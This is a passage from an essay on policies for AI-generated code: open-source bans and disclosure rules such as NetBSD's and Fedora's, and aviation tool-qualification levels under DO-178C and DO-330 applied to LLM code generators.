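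The bans began mainly with operating systems and other low-level software, such as Gentoo, NetBSD and QEMU. They have since spread to other projects, including the image editor GIMP and the game OpenTTD. Zig, the language from which agents translated Bun, also has a ban. The word "tainted" in the Tom's Hardware headline *Linux distros ban 'tainted' AI-generated code* comes from NetBSD's concern that an LLM may reproduce code whose license forbids the project to use it. This is close to jakkos's complaint, but NetBSD also has a legal interest. Some open-source licenses rely on copyright to enforce a requirement that anyone who distributes a modified version share its source, so they may give little protection to code that nobody owns.

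However, RedMonk finds that most policies give more weight to the quality of contributions and the burden on reviewers than to copyright. Even some strict projects allow AI-written documentation or translations. The tool and its training data are the same whether it writes code or text, so these exceptions make sense only if the projects care about how much harm a mistake would do or how hard it would be to find.

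Fedora, a version of Linux, makes contributors responsible for what they submit. Fighting with AI's *AI Standards* quotes its 2025 policy: "It is your responsibility to review, test, and understand everything you submit." Contributors add a line beginning "Assisted-by" to disclose that they used AI, but Fedora still treats them as the authors. This would satisfy Sanfilippo's claim to the code and part of norir's wish for an acknowledged collaboration, but it gives no credit to the people whose code trained the LLM. CodeNote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop* places the Linux kernel and LLVM in the same broad group as Fedora, with projects that accept AI-assisted work if a person stays involved.

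A contributor's willingness to take responsibility doesn't always satisfy the reviewers. When a member of the technical committee of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, submitted 19,000 lines generated with Claude Code, over 80 developers signed a petition to ban such contributions. Given the contributor's standing in the project, it's unlikely they objected because nobody would answer for the code. Somebody still had to review 19,000 lines that had taken far less work to write than handwritten code would have.

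Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer project curl, has complained about low-quality reports and code. CodeNote quotes him as saying that it hardly matters whether a person or an AI produced them, because "the net effect is the same". A project that agreed could limit the size of contributions or require tests without mentioning AI.

Bans depend more on how code is categorized than the other policies do, because they exclude code written by an LLM even if the contributor has understood and tested every line. Calling the work "automatic programming" would not get it accepted, but the wording of a ban can matter. If an LLM wrote a template and an ordinary generator produced a hundred files from it, a project would have to decide whether its ban covered all the files or only the template.

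### Checking tools in aviation

Aviation has unusually precise rules about when developers may rely on a tool without checking its output. DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software, and a companion, DO-330, covers tool qualification. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the European Union's aviation safety agency, directs companies developing new software to DO-178C, including its section on tool qualification.

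To qualify a tool, a company gathers evidence that people can rely on it for a particular job. According to *FTP 1055 Rev 3*, a paper from a forum of aviation software specialists, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. Frédéric Pothon emphasizes that a tool needs no qualification if people fully verify what it produces.

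Suppose a team draws a precise model of the software that controls an aircraft's wing flaps, and a generator turns the model into C. Unless the generator is qualified, the team has to verify the C code as if a programmer had typed it. With a qualified generator, the team may be able to skip some of those checks, such as comparing the code with the model line by line. According to AdaCore, which makes programming tools, an appendix to DO-330 discusses how much of this work a qualified generator can save.

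How much evidence a tool needs depends on what it could do wrong and how dangerous that would be. Rapita Systems, which specializes in testing aircraft software, lists five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The letters A to D rate the aircraft software itself, with A for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

| What the tool could do | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
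| Miss an error, when people also use it to reduce other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no effect on other checks | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A code generator belongs in the first row. An LLM that wrote the flap software would belong there too if the team wanted to use its code without fully verifying it. The table classifies tools by the harm they could do, so the team could not avoid the first row by calling the LLM a compiler or an assistant.

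Qualifying an LLM for that job would be very hard. People who rely on a qualified generator need to know that its code implements everything in the model and nothing else. Nobody has defined what that would mean for a request written in English. Starting from a formal model would remove that problem, but the team would still need convincing evidence about code the LLM had not yet written. Repeatability matters more here than in copyright, because tests of a tool are useful only if it keeps behaving the same way afterward, but repeatability alone would not be enough.

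The team could instead leave the LLM unqualified and verify all its code. Pothon calls this the typical approach with unqualified code generators, and says people can combine their own reviews and analyses with automatic checks by other tools. Some of those tools may need qualification too, but in the table, a checking tool for the most dangerous software needs only TQL-4 or TQL-5, while a generator needs TQL-1. The rules therefore make it much easier to rely on a checker than on a generator, although DO-330's guidance adds cautions about using one tool to verify another.

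An LLM could also help the team write a conventional generator. The evidence required for TQL-1 would still be expensive to produce, but it would concern the generator's fixed rules rather than the LLM.
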